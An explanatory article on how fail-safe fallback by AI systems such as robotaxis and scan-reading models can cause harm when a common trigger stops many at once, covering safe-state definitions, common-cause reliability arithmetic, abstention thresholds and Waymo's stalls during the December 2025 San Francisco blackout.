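# Simultaneous Fail-Safe Stops by AI Systems in Emergencies

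## What does a fail-safe system do, and what makes its safe state safe?

When a train's control equipment detects a fault, it applies the brakes and the train stops. The passengers are delayed but in little danger, because signals keep the next train out of that stretch of line. An aircraft may develop the same kind of fault in its flight computers, but it can't stop in midair, so its designers have to give it some way to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

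A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and entering a condition that its designers assume to be safe. The train is the textbook example, and many AI systems follow the same pattern. A driverless taxi that cannot see the road ahead clearly pulls over or stops where it is, a program that reads medical scans passes a doubtful one to a radiologist, and a chatbot refuses. As long as this happens to one system at a time, other drivers and staff can cover for it. But a power cut, a network outage or a bad software update can act as a common trigger, a single event that sends many systems into fallback together, possibly during an emergency, when people most need the service. How dangerous this is depends first on what it means to call a stopped system safe, and engineers agree on that less than one would expect for such an old idea.

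### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, compared definitions used in car engineering and found more than twenty publications that used terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them. Some authors who defined "fail-operational" reserved it for a system that keeps all its functions after a fault, while others used it for one that keeps only enough function to reach a safe stop. Outside the car industry, they found "fail-safe" used to mean "designed not to fail", which is close to the opposite of its usual meaning.

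Their own scheme starts from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Some risk remains, but it is below a threshold that people accept. Those people have to include everyone affected, which for a car means the cyclist behind it as well as the passenger. Let $f$ stand for a combination of simultaneous faults. The system's operability $o(f)$ is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer does so, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. For a system that scores 1, the scheme then compares the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ that a fault-free system should deliver.

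| Term | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-operational | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$ | Steering with two motors, either of which can do the whole job |
| Fail-degraded | $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$ | The "limp-home" mode of an engine, which lets a trip continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | $o(f)=0$ | A steering motor that goes slack on a fault |
| Fail-unsafe | $o(f)=-1$ | Any system that cannot hold a safe state under those faults |

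Stolte and colleagues describe a car with purely electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, push the steering rack. On a fault, motor A drops to zero torque, which makes it fail-safe for that fault. The effect on the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less than that, but still enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B also drops to zero torque at the same moment, for the same reason, the car has no steering, even though each motor has done what its designers intended.

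For this reason Stolte and colleagues attach the label to a fault combination and not to the system. Car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time ($|f|=1$), and a label based on this assumption doesn't cover simultaneous faults. They also cite Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, for the point that the safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. A computer that has shut itself down is in the same condition on the train and on the aircraft, so the shutdown alone doesn't establish that either is safe.

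### What sets off a fallback, and what the system does then

Fallback is whatever a system does instead of its normal task when it detects a fault or when its own output looks unreliable. To detect either, it must monitor its own performance. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes how earlier research vehicles did this. Regular "heartbeat" signals and message counters showed whether the sensors and programs were running at all, and quality measures, such as how far the car strayed from its intended course, showed how well they were running.

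For a machine-learning model, the usual measure is a confidence score. The designer picks a threshold, and the model gives no decision when its score falls below it. This is called abstention, and it covers refusing, staying silent and passing the case on. Unfamiliar input is harder to catch, because a model can be highly confident about something unlike anything in its training data. Designers therefore add separate detectors for it or specify in advance the conditions under which the system may run. In automated driving, these conditions, such as the kind of road, weather and time of day, make up the "operational design domain". Leaving that domain triggers a fallback even if every component works. Losing the radio link to the control centre can also trigger one. Operators can stop a system even without a fault, as when a company halts its fleet or withdraws a model because of a news report.

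*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to break off its trip. It groups them into failures within the design domain, situations where the car reaches the limits of that domain, and events that the design never considered. The reasons also differ in how many cars they would affect. A hardware fault or an occupant who grabs the controls strands one car. Many others, such as flash ice, fog, flooding, a dead radio connection or a failure of the traffic management system, affect every car in the area.

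The system's response varies just as much. Halting is the simplest response. In a handover, the system passes the task to a person, who needs time to take it up; the driver of a car may get only several seconds. A simpler backup can also take over. Stolte and colleagues describe one from a German research project, a separate emergency program called Safe Halt. It stops the car along a path that the main system planned beforehand, using independent sensing to check that path for obstacles.

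Many driverless fleets add remote assistance, in which staff respond to a vehicle's requests for help from a distance without driving it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a similar kind of outside help fails. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Halfway through the site, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car properly. The car's own driving system may not stop it properly either, because it wasn't designed for construction sites. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. A fallback that depends on a radio link therefore needs another fallback in case the link fails.

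### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a car's minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre. At level 3, the automated system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, J3016 allows the vehicle to return to the depot, move out of the traffic lane or stop in its current path.

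A car can reach this condition and still not be in a safe state. "Minimal" means that the risk is the lowest the car could achieve at that moment, whereas a safe state requires risk below a fixed threshold, and the best available option may well exceed it. Stolte and colleagues make this point and show that the standards differ. A draft of ISO 21448 treated the two as the same, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. There is some evidence, from a simulation rather than crash records, that a fallback can leave a car in an unsafe state. Several of the researchers behind the construction-site example had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that on their assumptions such a stop can count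 as unsafe, even though it is about the simplest fallback a car can have.

The definition also covers only the risk of a crash. A robotaxi stopped across the exit of a fire station with its lights flashing may pose almost no crash risk, but the definition does not count the harm to people waiting for the fire engine it blocks.

### Smith's case for a floor

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised a different objection in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022). If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach in its circumstances, then every system that reliably stops will reach it. But reliably reaching it is what makes a system level 4. A car that simply brakes to a halt in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3. Under this definition it would be level 4, and level 3 would cease to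 exist.

J3016 partly supports him here. According to one of its notes, a level 3 system that can automatically reach the minimal risk condition where there is a clear shoulder, but not where there is none, does not count as level 4. The note is hard to make sense of unless stopping in the lane at least sometimes fails to meet the condition.

Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best that this car can do now, given the limits of the road, the vehicle and its driving system. The *expected* condition allows for the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not for those of the driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver of any kind could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets the expectation. A stop in the lane also meets it if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. If the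 car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, and it should stop there. But the driving system has still failed, because the car could roll and the shoulder was free. Smith therefore requires the car to stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A developer who leaves out an adequate backup power supply cannot then use the loss of power to justify a lower expectation.

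The floor only determines whether a stop counts as a success. It does not require a car that can no longer sense its surroundings to try to reach the roadside. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw (it is unclear, for example, on which side a brake actuator falls), though J3016 already relies on such a line elsewhere. He returned to the argument in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after robotaxis stopped in intersections and live lanes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. In his view, a vehicle is arguably level 3 if it just pauses in a live lane to wait for remote assistance where a human driver would not.

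The circularity seems real, and the floor would remove it, but the floor would help less when many cars stop together. Smith's test applies to one vehicle in its environment, which includes a shoulder already full of stopped robotaxis. Under his wording, the next car to arrive could stop in the traffic lane and still meet the expectation.

SAE does not appear to have published a revised J3016 since April 2021. ISO publishes the same taxonomy jointly with SAE as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and ISO's website still lists the first edition. A revision is under way, however. A catalogue entry for the ISO/SAE document gives its stage as "to be revised", and the German standards institute DIN dates the start of the project to August 2023.

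Smith expects the term to become "mitigated risk condition", which may not be the change he wants. The phrase has already reached the drafting of a United Nations regulation on automated driving, where an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the annexes. The new name no longer suggests that the remaining risk is as low as it could be, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. In an April 2026 proposal, SAE pointed out that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place to stop.

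### What the surroundings have to do

Stolte and colleagues hold that one must look at the neighbouring systems to judge whether a safe state is suitable. When an automated car pulls over, other road users may have to adapt. The slack steering motor is harmless because the other motor can still steer, and the halted train is safe because the signals behind it stop other trains. When the program declines to read a scan, a radiologist must have time to read it.

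The surroundings also have to tolerate a stop for as long as it lasts, and there are few detailed rules for ending one. Under European Union rules, as Kröger and Brettin report, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after a self-check or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. A 2024 ISO standard requires human interaction every time. The regulations hardly describe what the operator should do, and Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for a car whose fault will not clear. One operator may also be responsible for several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge the condition by how often vehicles enter it, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly someone resolves it. A common trigger increases both the number of stops and the time needed to resolve them, because many vehicles stop at once and then wait for the same few people.

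Every fail-safe default therefore rests on the assumption that other people and machines can cope with the stopped system until it starts again. Their reserve is the number of simultaneous stops they can handle before harm rises steeply. It depends on the width of the road, the number of staff on shift and how busy both already are, so a developer cannot find it by testing one car or one model, however thoroughly.

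## When does a stop that is safe for one system become harmful for many?

When one driverless taxi stops at the kerb and waits twenty minutes for help, its passenger is late and other drivers go round it. A thousand such stops become dangerous only if three conditions hold: one event sends many systems into fallback within a short time, the surrounding people and machines have limited spare capacity to deal with them, and harm rises steeply once the stops exceed that capacity. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of stops, a thousand at once would be no worse than a thousand spread over a year.

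Simultaneous fallback is itself a harm when every system does what its designers intended, but damage follows because so many do it at once. A rough test is whether most of the damage would disappear if the same stops were scattered over several months. If a car brakes in front of a cyclist, the injury doesn't count, since it would happen whether or not any other car stopped. Damage from the trigger itself doesn't count either. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and two human drivers collide, the stopped robotaxis didn't cause the collision.

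Stops cause harm in three ways. Users lose service, so passengers are stranded and scans go unread. A stopped system may obstruct people who never used it, such as an ambulance crew behind a row of parked robotaxis. And work shifts to others, including remote staff, police officers and radiologists. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public reports of badly placed stops by automated vehicles and found both obstruction and extra work for emergency crews. A chatbot that refuses requests doesn't physically obstruct anyone, so its harms are mostly lost service and shifted work. The company running a system notices lost service quickly because it loses revenue, but much of the harm from obstruction falls on other people.

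### A thousand vehicles

If each vehicle in a fleet of a thousand has a probability of 0.001 of stopping in any given hour, and every stop lasts an hour, then on average one vehicle is stopped at a time. When the stops are independent, ten or more vehicles will be stopped in the same hour only about once in a thousand years.

If a tenth of that probability instead comes from a common trigger that stops every vehicle, each vehicle still stops with probability 0.001 per hour (0.0009 from independent causes and 0.0001 from the trigger). The fleet still averages one stop per hour, because $1000 \times 0.0009 + 1000 \times 0.0001 = 1$. But in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months, all thousand vehicles stop together. A regulator who looked only at stops per vehicle-hour could not tell the two fleets apart.

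The common trigger is worse only if harm grows faster than in proportion to the number of vehicles stopped at once. If, for illustration, harm grows with the square of that number, the expected harm per hour is about 2 units for the independent fleet and about 102 for the fleet with the common trigger, some fifty times as much for the same average number of stops. If harm instead levelled off, so that the five-hundredth stop added almost nothing, bunching the stops would be an advantage. Railways use this when they close a line for one weekend and do all the repairs together.

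Reliability engineers call that tenth the beta factor. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), splits an item's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part $\lambda_I$ and a shared part $\lambda_c$, and defines

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}.$$

Beta is also the probability that a given failure belongs to a shared event. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. He notes that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, including the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. A robotaxi fleet in one city shares nearly all of these. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor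 to redundant software in digital control systems, starting from the attributes that couple the copies.

A beta of a tenth is an assumption, and it may well be too low for identical cars on one mobile network. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating beta. According to Rausand, it gives 0.5% to 5% for the computer that decides on a shutdown, and 1% to 10% for the sensors and valves. At 0.5%, the thousand vehicles would all stop together about once in 23 years. But the checklist is meant for redundant equipment in an industrial plant, where designers can separate the units and vary their technology, and it gives a lower beta when they do. Even for industrial plants, the evidence is thin. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, says that few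 people outside the nuclear industry have systematically investigated field experience of shared failures.

The beta-factor model also assumes, as Rausand points out, that a failure affects either one item or all of them, whereas a power cut might stop only half the fleet. If the trigger still accounts for a tenth of each vehicle's stops, it must then occur twice as often, so 500 vehicles stop at once about every seven months. Under the squared-harm assumption, this halves the expected harm from the trigger, but that harm is still far above the independent fleet's. A shared cause produces simultaneous fallback only if the next system stops before the previous ones have recovered. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a production room makes all the gas detectors more likely to fail, but the failures may come a long time apart.

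### What process safety calls a safe failure

Oil platforms and chemical plants have had automatic shutdown systems for decades, and their engineers call an unnecessary shutdown "spurious." Under the standard, a fault is a "safe failure" if it activates the safety function unnecessarily and puts the equipment into a safe state, or makes such an activation more likely. A valve that closes for no reason has therefore failed safely. The definition concerns an element or subsystem and the equipment it protects, regardless of how many other installations shut down in the same minute.

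The reliability engineers Mary Ann Lundteigen and Marvin Rausand have questioned how harmless these failures are. Their 2008 paper, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, lists lost production, stress on components and hazards while the plant is restored. Their later teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add that false alarms erode trust in the safety system and that an unneeded activation can create a hazard. For example, an airbag may inflate while someone is driving, or a valve may close on the outlet of a separator, the vessel that splits oil from gas and water.

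They also distinguish three levels. A spurious *operation* activates one component, a spurious *trip* carries out the whole safety function, and a spurious *shutdown* halts some or all of the process. The distinction is useful for fleets because one car can stop without stopping the service. Simultaneous fallback adds a higher level, at which many separate processes halt together. These halts aren't always spurious, because a blackout or a flood can give every car a good reason to stop.

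Other standards are stricter about spurious activation than IEC 61508. IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, requires designers to estimate the rate of spurious activation and consider it when choosing a design, though according to Lundteigen and Rausand it doesn't say how. OREDA, the offshore industry's reliability database, classes these activations as critical failures because they interrupt production. The technical report ISO/TR 12489 calls for explicitly balancing safety and production.

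The arithmetic explains why a balance is necessary. Put two shutdown valves on one pipeline, either of which can stop the flow. The pipeline is now less likely to stay open in an emergency, but either valve can also close by mistake, so the rate of spurious closures roughly doubles. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* calls this proneness a side-effect of fail-safe design. The usual cure is voting. With three detectors, for example, the system shuts down only if at least two call for it. For this arrangement Lundteigen and Rausand's general formula gives an approximate spurious trip rate, from faults in the detectors themselves, of

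$$6\,[(1-\beta)\lambda]^2\,T + \beta\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which one detector activates by mistake, $T$ is the time needed to restore it, and $\beta$ is the shared fraction of those mistakes. Take one mistake per 100,000 hours, a restoration time of eight hours and a beta of 10%. The shared term is then more than 250 times the independent one. Voting has removed nearly all the separate mistakes, and what remains is almost entirely shared.

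Something similar should happen to a fleet as it matures. Engineers fix the faults that strand single cars, because these occur every day, and the share of stops with a common cause rises. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn against using the beta for one kind of failure to describe another. A stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing when it should, but it can't make the valve close too early. So a company that has measured how often its cars' sensors fail together still doesn't know how often its cars will stop together.

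### How fast the reserve runs out

In *Collective behavior and emergent risks in a model of human- and autonomously-driven vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017) simulated what would happen if many hacked cars stopped at once to protect themselves, a response that had been proposed with a single car in mind. In the simulation, traffic flow fell substantially when more than 10 to 20% of vehicles were disabled.

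Their follow-up explains why the fall is so abrupt. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, treat a road as blocked when disabled cars happen to line up across all its lanes. For a two-lane road the probability is

$$P = 1-\left[1-\frac{s}{L}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)\right]^{(L\rho)^2},$$

where $L$ is the length of the road, $\rho$ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, and $s$ is the smallest gap that lets another car weave between two of them (14 metres, measured between their centres). On one kilometre of road, one disabled car per lane gives a 3% chance of a complete blockage. Three per lane give 22%, six give 64% and twelve give 98%. The square in the exponent does most of the work: with $n$ cars in each lane there are $n^2$ pairs, and any one pair can close the road.

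They applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled vehicles per kilometre per lane, roughly a tenth of what the streets can hold, the network broke into disconnected pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Traffic records for New York show at most about 30 accidents at the same time, far below that level, so the risk would not be apparent from everyday experience.

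In this model, cars stop wherever they happen to be, so it overstates the effect of robotaxis that reach the kerb. More than 95% of Manhattan's street links stayed open with up to about 2,500 vehicles disabled, so a thousand spread evenly over Manhattan would probably not split the island into disconnected areas. Local effects could still be serious. In one run, 2,500 disabled vehicles across the island blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

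Staff are also a reserve, and planners who work with averages can easily misjudge whether they have enough. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumes that a vehicle requests help once every 397 hours and that each request takes five minutes. In the emergency that the paper considers, 147,000 vehicles might request help at once. Even if all the operators were on duty and free, each would have nearly eight requests to handle, and the last vehicles would wait more than half an hour. In practice, the operators would work for different companies, and a problem that stops 147,000 cars may well take longer than five minutes to solve.

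Staffing research has begun to account for requests that arrive together. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses driverless taxis as an example and calculates how many operators a fleet needs if requests arrive 100, 250 or 500 at a time and the probability that they outnumber the operators is to be kept to 0.001. The calculation uses the ratio of operators to batch size, so the largest plausible batch matters as well as the average rate of requests. A similar problem arises when a model passes doubtful cases to human experts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps each expert's cases within each period, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be impossible on a given day.

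### Stops that cause further stops

A stopped system can also trigger stops in others. Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre includes traffic jams, accidents and other people breaking traffic rules. A stopped car can cause all three. Traffic backs up behind it, and human drivers cross the centre line to get past. The next automated car then meets a scene less like the ones its designers prepared it for, which makes it more likely to stop too.

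This feedback differs from a common trigger. In a common-cause failure, the shared cause makes each item fail directly. In what Rausand calls a cascading failure, the first item to fail shifts its load onto its neighbours, which then fail and shift it further. A blackout can start both. If each stop causes $r$ further stops on average and $r$ is below 1, one initial stop leads to $1/(1-r)$ stops in total, which is two for $r=0.5$ and ten for $r=0.9$. If $r$ is 1 or above, the chain can continue until someone clears the road or nearly every car in the area has stopped. $r$ also varies with conditions, because a stop that would confuse nobody on an empty street may close one that is already half full of stationary cars.

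The remote operators who help the cars are part of the feedback loop. Kröger and Brettin expect them to make more errors when sudden heavy demand follows a quiet period. Slower or mistaken help leaves cars standing for longer, so more of the other cars encounter them. This feedback is plausible, but $r$ still has to be measured for real fleets.

### When should a unit abstain?

A system that can abstain has to weigh the cost of a possible error against the cost of giving no answer. C. K. Chow gave the standard solution in papers on automatic recognition in 1957 and 1970. Let $e$ be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $a$ the cost of abstaining. The system should abstain when

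$$eL > a.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule with the penalty for an error set to 1. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, a model choosing between two answers should decide only when it is more than 80% sure of one.

The simplest form of the rule treats $a$ as a constant, but it can vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets it depend on the individual case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that passes questions to a limited number of experts, and makes the penalty for deferring depend on how busy the experts are.

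Suppose the harm from stopping a unit rises with the share $q$ of units that have already stopped, so that $a = 1+20q$, and let $L = 100$. These numbers are invented for illustration. When no other unit has stopped, a unit should stop if its error probability exceeds 1%. When 80% have stopped, the harm from its own stop is 17, so the threshold rises to 17%.

That still leaves out the harm to the other units. The total harm from all the stops, per unit in the fleet, is $q(1+20q)$, so one more stop adds about $1+40q$ to the fleet's total. At $q=0.8$ this is 33, of which 17 comes from the unit's own stop and 16 from making the other units' stops more harmful. To minimize total harm, the unit should stop only if its error probability exceeds 33%.

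| Share already stopped ($q$) | Threshold for $e$, own cost only | Threshold for $e$, cost to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% |

Suppose an emergency raises every unit's error probability to 10%. If the designers fixed the threshold at 1%, which was right for a unit stopping alone, the whole fleet stops and each unit's loss is 21, compared with an expected loss of 10 if they had all carried on. If each unit instead knew $q$ and considered only its own loss, units would keep stopping until the loss from stopping also reached 10, which happens at $q=0.45$. Every unit would then have an expected loss of 10, the same as if none had stopped. The best result has 22.5% of the units stopping, with an average loss of about 9. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from giving up the fixed threshold rather than from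 making each unit consider the others.

In practice, a car usually can't observe $q$. The company's control centre might know it, but a car that stopped because it lost its radio link can't get it from there.

Bank regulators face a related conflict between individual and systemic risk. Suppose there are two banks, each of which fails if it loses more than 20% of its assets, and two investments. Each investment independently loses 30% of its value with probability 9%, and all of it with probability 1%. If each bank holds a different investment, each fails with probability 10%, and both fail with probability 1%. If each bank holds half of both, its own risk of failure drops to 2.8%. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together, and the probability of a double failure rises from 1% to 2.8%. Diversifying is still better for the economy unless a double failure costs more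 than ten times as much as a single one. It may well, since an economy can usually absorb one failed bank but struggles when many fail at once.

The parallel with automated systems is imperfect because a failed bank has not entered a safe state. But like the diversified portfolio, a well-tested stopping rule can make each car safer while causing all the cars to stop together if they all run it.

### Errors can come in bulk too

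The calculation with Chow's rule kept the harm from each error fixed at 100, which is its most questionable assumption. Cars that share software and maps can make the same mistake as easily as they can make the same stop. If each of a thousand cars has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, about 100 cars go wrong. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 10% chance that all thousand go wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but under the squared-harm assumption from the fleet example, the correlated errors are about ten times as harmful.

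This can restore the case for stopping. If $L$ triples to 300 in the emergency, the harm per unit is 30 if the whole fleet carries on and 21 if it all stops. The ideal mixture, with 72.5% of the units stopped, reduces the harm to about 19.5 per unit, so stopping everything does nearly as well. If $L$ rises tenfold, stopping everything is the best choice, since carrying on causes harm of 100 per unit and even the last stop adds only 41. An emergency can also raise $e$ by more than the system detects, since models are often overconfident on unfamiliar input. In some recorded cases, carrying on did more damage than a mass stop would have.

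A stopping threshold tuned on one unit can be wrong when the same event triggers a thousand, but this doesn't by itself mean that automated systems should keep going. The right correction depends on whether the harm from stops or the harm from errors rises faster as more units are affected. For taxis on dark streets, a wrong move can kill a pedestrian while a stop blocks a lane, which favours stopping until the blocked lanes start to hold up ambulances. If a program that sorts medical scans stops, a scan that nobody has time to read may harm the patient in the same way as a wrong answer would.

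## What happened when robotaxi fleets stopped together?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, were working in the area. They crossed thousands of dark intersections, but some stopped and sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. By early evening the workers could no longer keep up with the requests. Cars stood in intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and a few got in the way of fire crews and an ambulance.

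The stops during the blackout are probably the best-documented simultaneous fallback of a robotaxi fleet, though Waymo was slow to release the figures. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked about the blackout at a conference on 9 January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) filed a count of stops and an outline of the day with the commission.

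### The blackout by the clock

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. For several hours its cars drove through the affected intersections without notable trouble and kept carrying passengers. At about 3 PM the company began calling some cars back to the depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At 4 PM its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that service was continuing, according to a Chronicle report republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

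At about 5 PM the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections until they got one. At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM. The public learned of the suspension a little after 7 PM, when Mission Local (2025) received a statement from a spokeswoman.

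It isn't clear whether the mayor's intervention caused the suspension. Two days later, he said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road at once, and that the company had complied (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo attributes its decision to street conditions. The text messages suggest that nobody told the mayor about the suspension immediately, so he may have asked for it after it had already happened.

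Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because cars that were already out still had to find somewhere to pull over or drive back to the depot through more dark intersections. At 8:24 PM Mawakana wrote to the mayor that all the locations were clear but that her teams were still finding new ones. The site Lightsource reported that callers to 311, the city's non-emergency line, made 20 complaints about Waymo cars impeding traffic between 4:30 PM and just after 10 PM. One caller's bus had waited almost 15 minutes to cross an intersection. Tow trucks worked for hours, and service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

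Waymo's filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before 5 PM that day, and a driver later testified that he had sat in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo. Darkness and rain may have made the cars' detections less certain. Traffic may also have become heavy enough by then to make the crossings harder.

### How a cautious check became a queue

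Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it may proceed, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer.

A few days after the blackout, Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced this check as a precaution in its early deployment and that the check had worked in smaller outages. This is plausible because when a single junction loses power, only a handful of cars send requests, each gets a quick answer, and the check takes a few seconds. In the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining was almost zero. The penalty rose once hundreds of cars were driving among dark signals, but the rule in the car stayed the same.

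A queue can form quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle, even when the average load looks manageable. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute for the whole fleet if the crossings were spread evenly from noon to 11 PM. Only some crossings prompted a request, but the requests did not arrive evenly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, the waits are usually short. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the last will wait six minutes. Because requests need to rise by only a third to cause this, a manager who looked at the control room at 4 PM might have seen nothing wrong.

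Waymo has not disclosed how many remote operators were answering requests from its cars, and its representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars when city supervisors asked in March 2026. Tandon and colleagues mention an unnamed company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If Waymo had about that many, simultaneous requests from a tenth of the cars in the blackout area would have outnumbered them.

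Some of the stops probably caused further stops. Waymo's filing lists several causes of that day's stops, including other drivers' erratic behaviour, the extra congestion from the outage, and yielding behind another stationary vehicle. It gives no number for any of these three, so we still can't estimate how many further stops each stop caused.

The blackout also made it harder to deal with stopped cars. It cut power at Waymo's facilities when the company needed to bring cars in. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests slowed responses on the hotline that police and fire crews use to get stalled cars moved. A planner who counted the remote staff, depots and hotline as independent backups would have overestimated how many stopped cars the city could handle.

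Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and formerly advised the US road safety regulator, made a similar point in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She said remote operations exist so that people are there when the system does not respond as it should, and she wants companies to keep a backup for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. An earthquake is a worrying prospect because it could take down the radio link, which kept working at least partly during the blackout. Requests got through then, and most cars eventually received an answer or found another way to continue. Without the link, a car waiting for an answer would stay stopped until someone came to fetch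 it.

It is hard to say how much safety the check added, because neither the filing nor the blog post gives the number of times a remote worker said no. Waymo maintains that its cars can confidently recognize a dead signal in most contexts, which suggests that the workers usually confirmed the car's assessment. If they said no once in ten thousand requests, the company could have dropped the check for the evening at little risk, but if they said no once in fifty, letting the cars go without an answer might have caused collisions, and the queue would seem justified. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they send fewer requests, which suggests that the company considers many of the requests unnecessary.

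### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area at some point. Together they logged 1,593 stoppage events, which California's reporting rules define as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

Many accounts have reported the number of stops as the number of cars that stopped. Local News Matters wrote that the blackout had made over 1,500 vehicles inoperable, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Those counts can't be right, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area. The average was 1.9 stops per car, but some cars may have stopped five or six times and others not at all. Waymo has not published the number of different cars that stopped.

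Not all the stops happened at dark signals. Waymo's count includes cars that met congested merges or other routine obstacles, and cars that stopped because of traffic jams caused by the outage. The company also objects to the definition, arguing that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each event. This is a fair objection, although a car that stands in a lane for two minutes blocks the lane whether or not it needed help.

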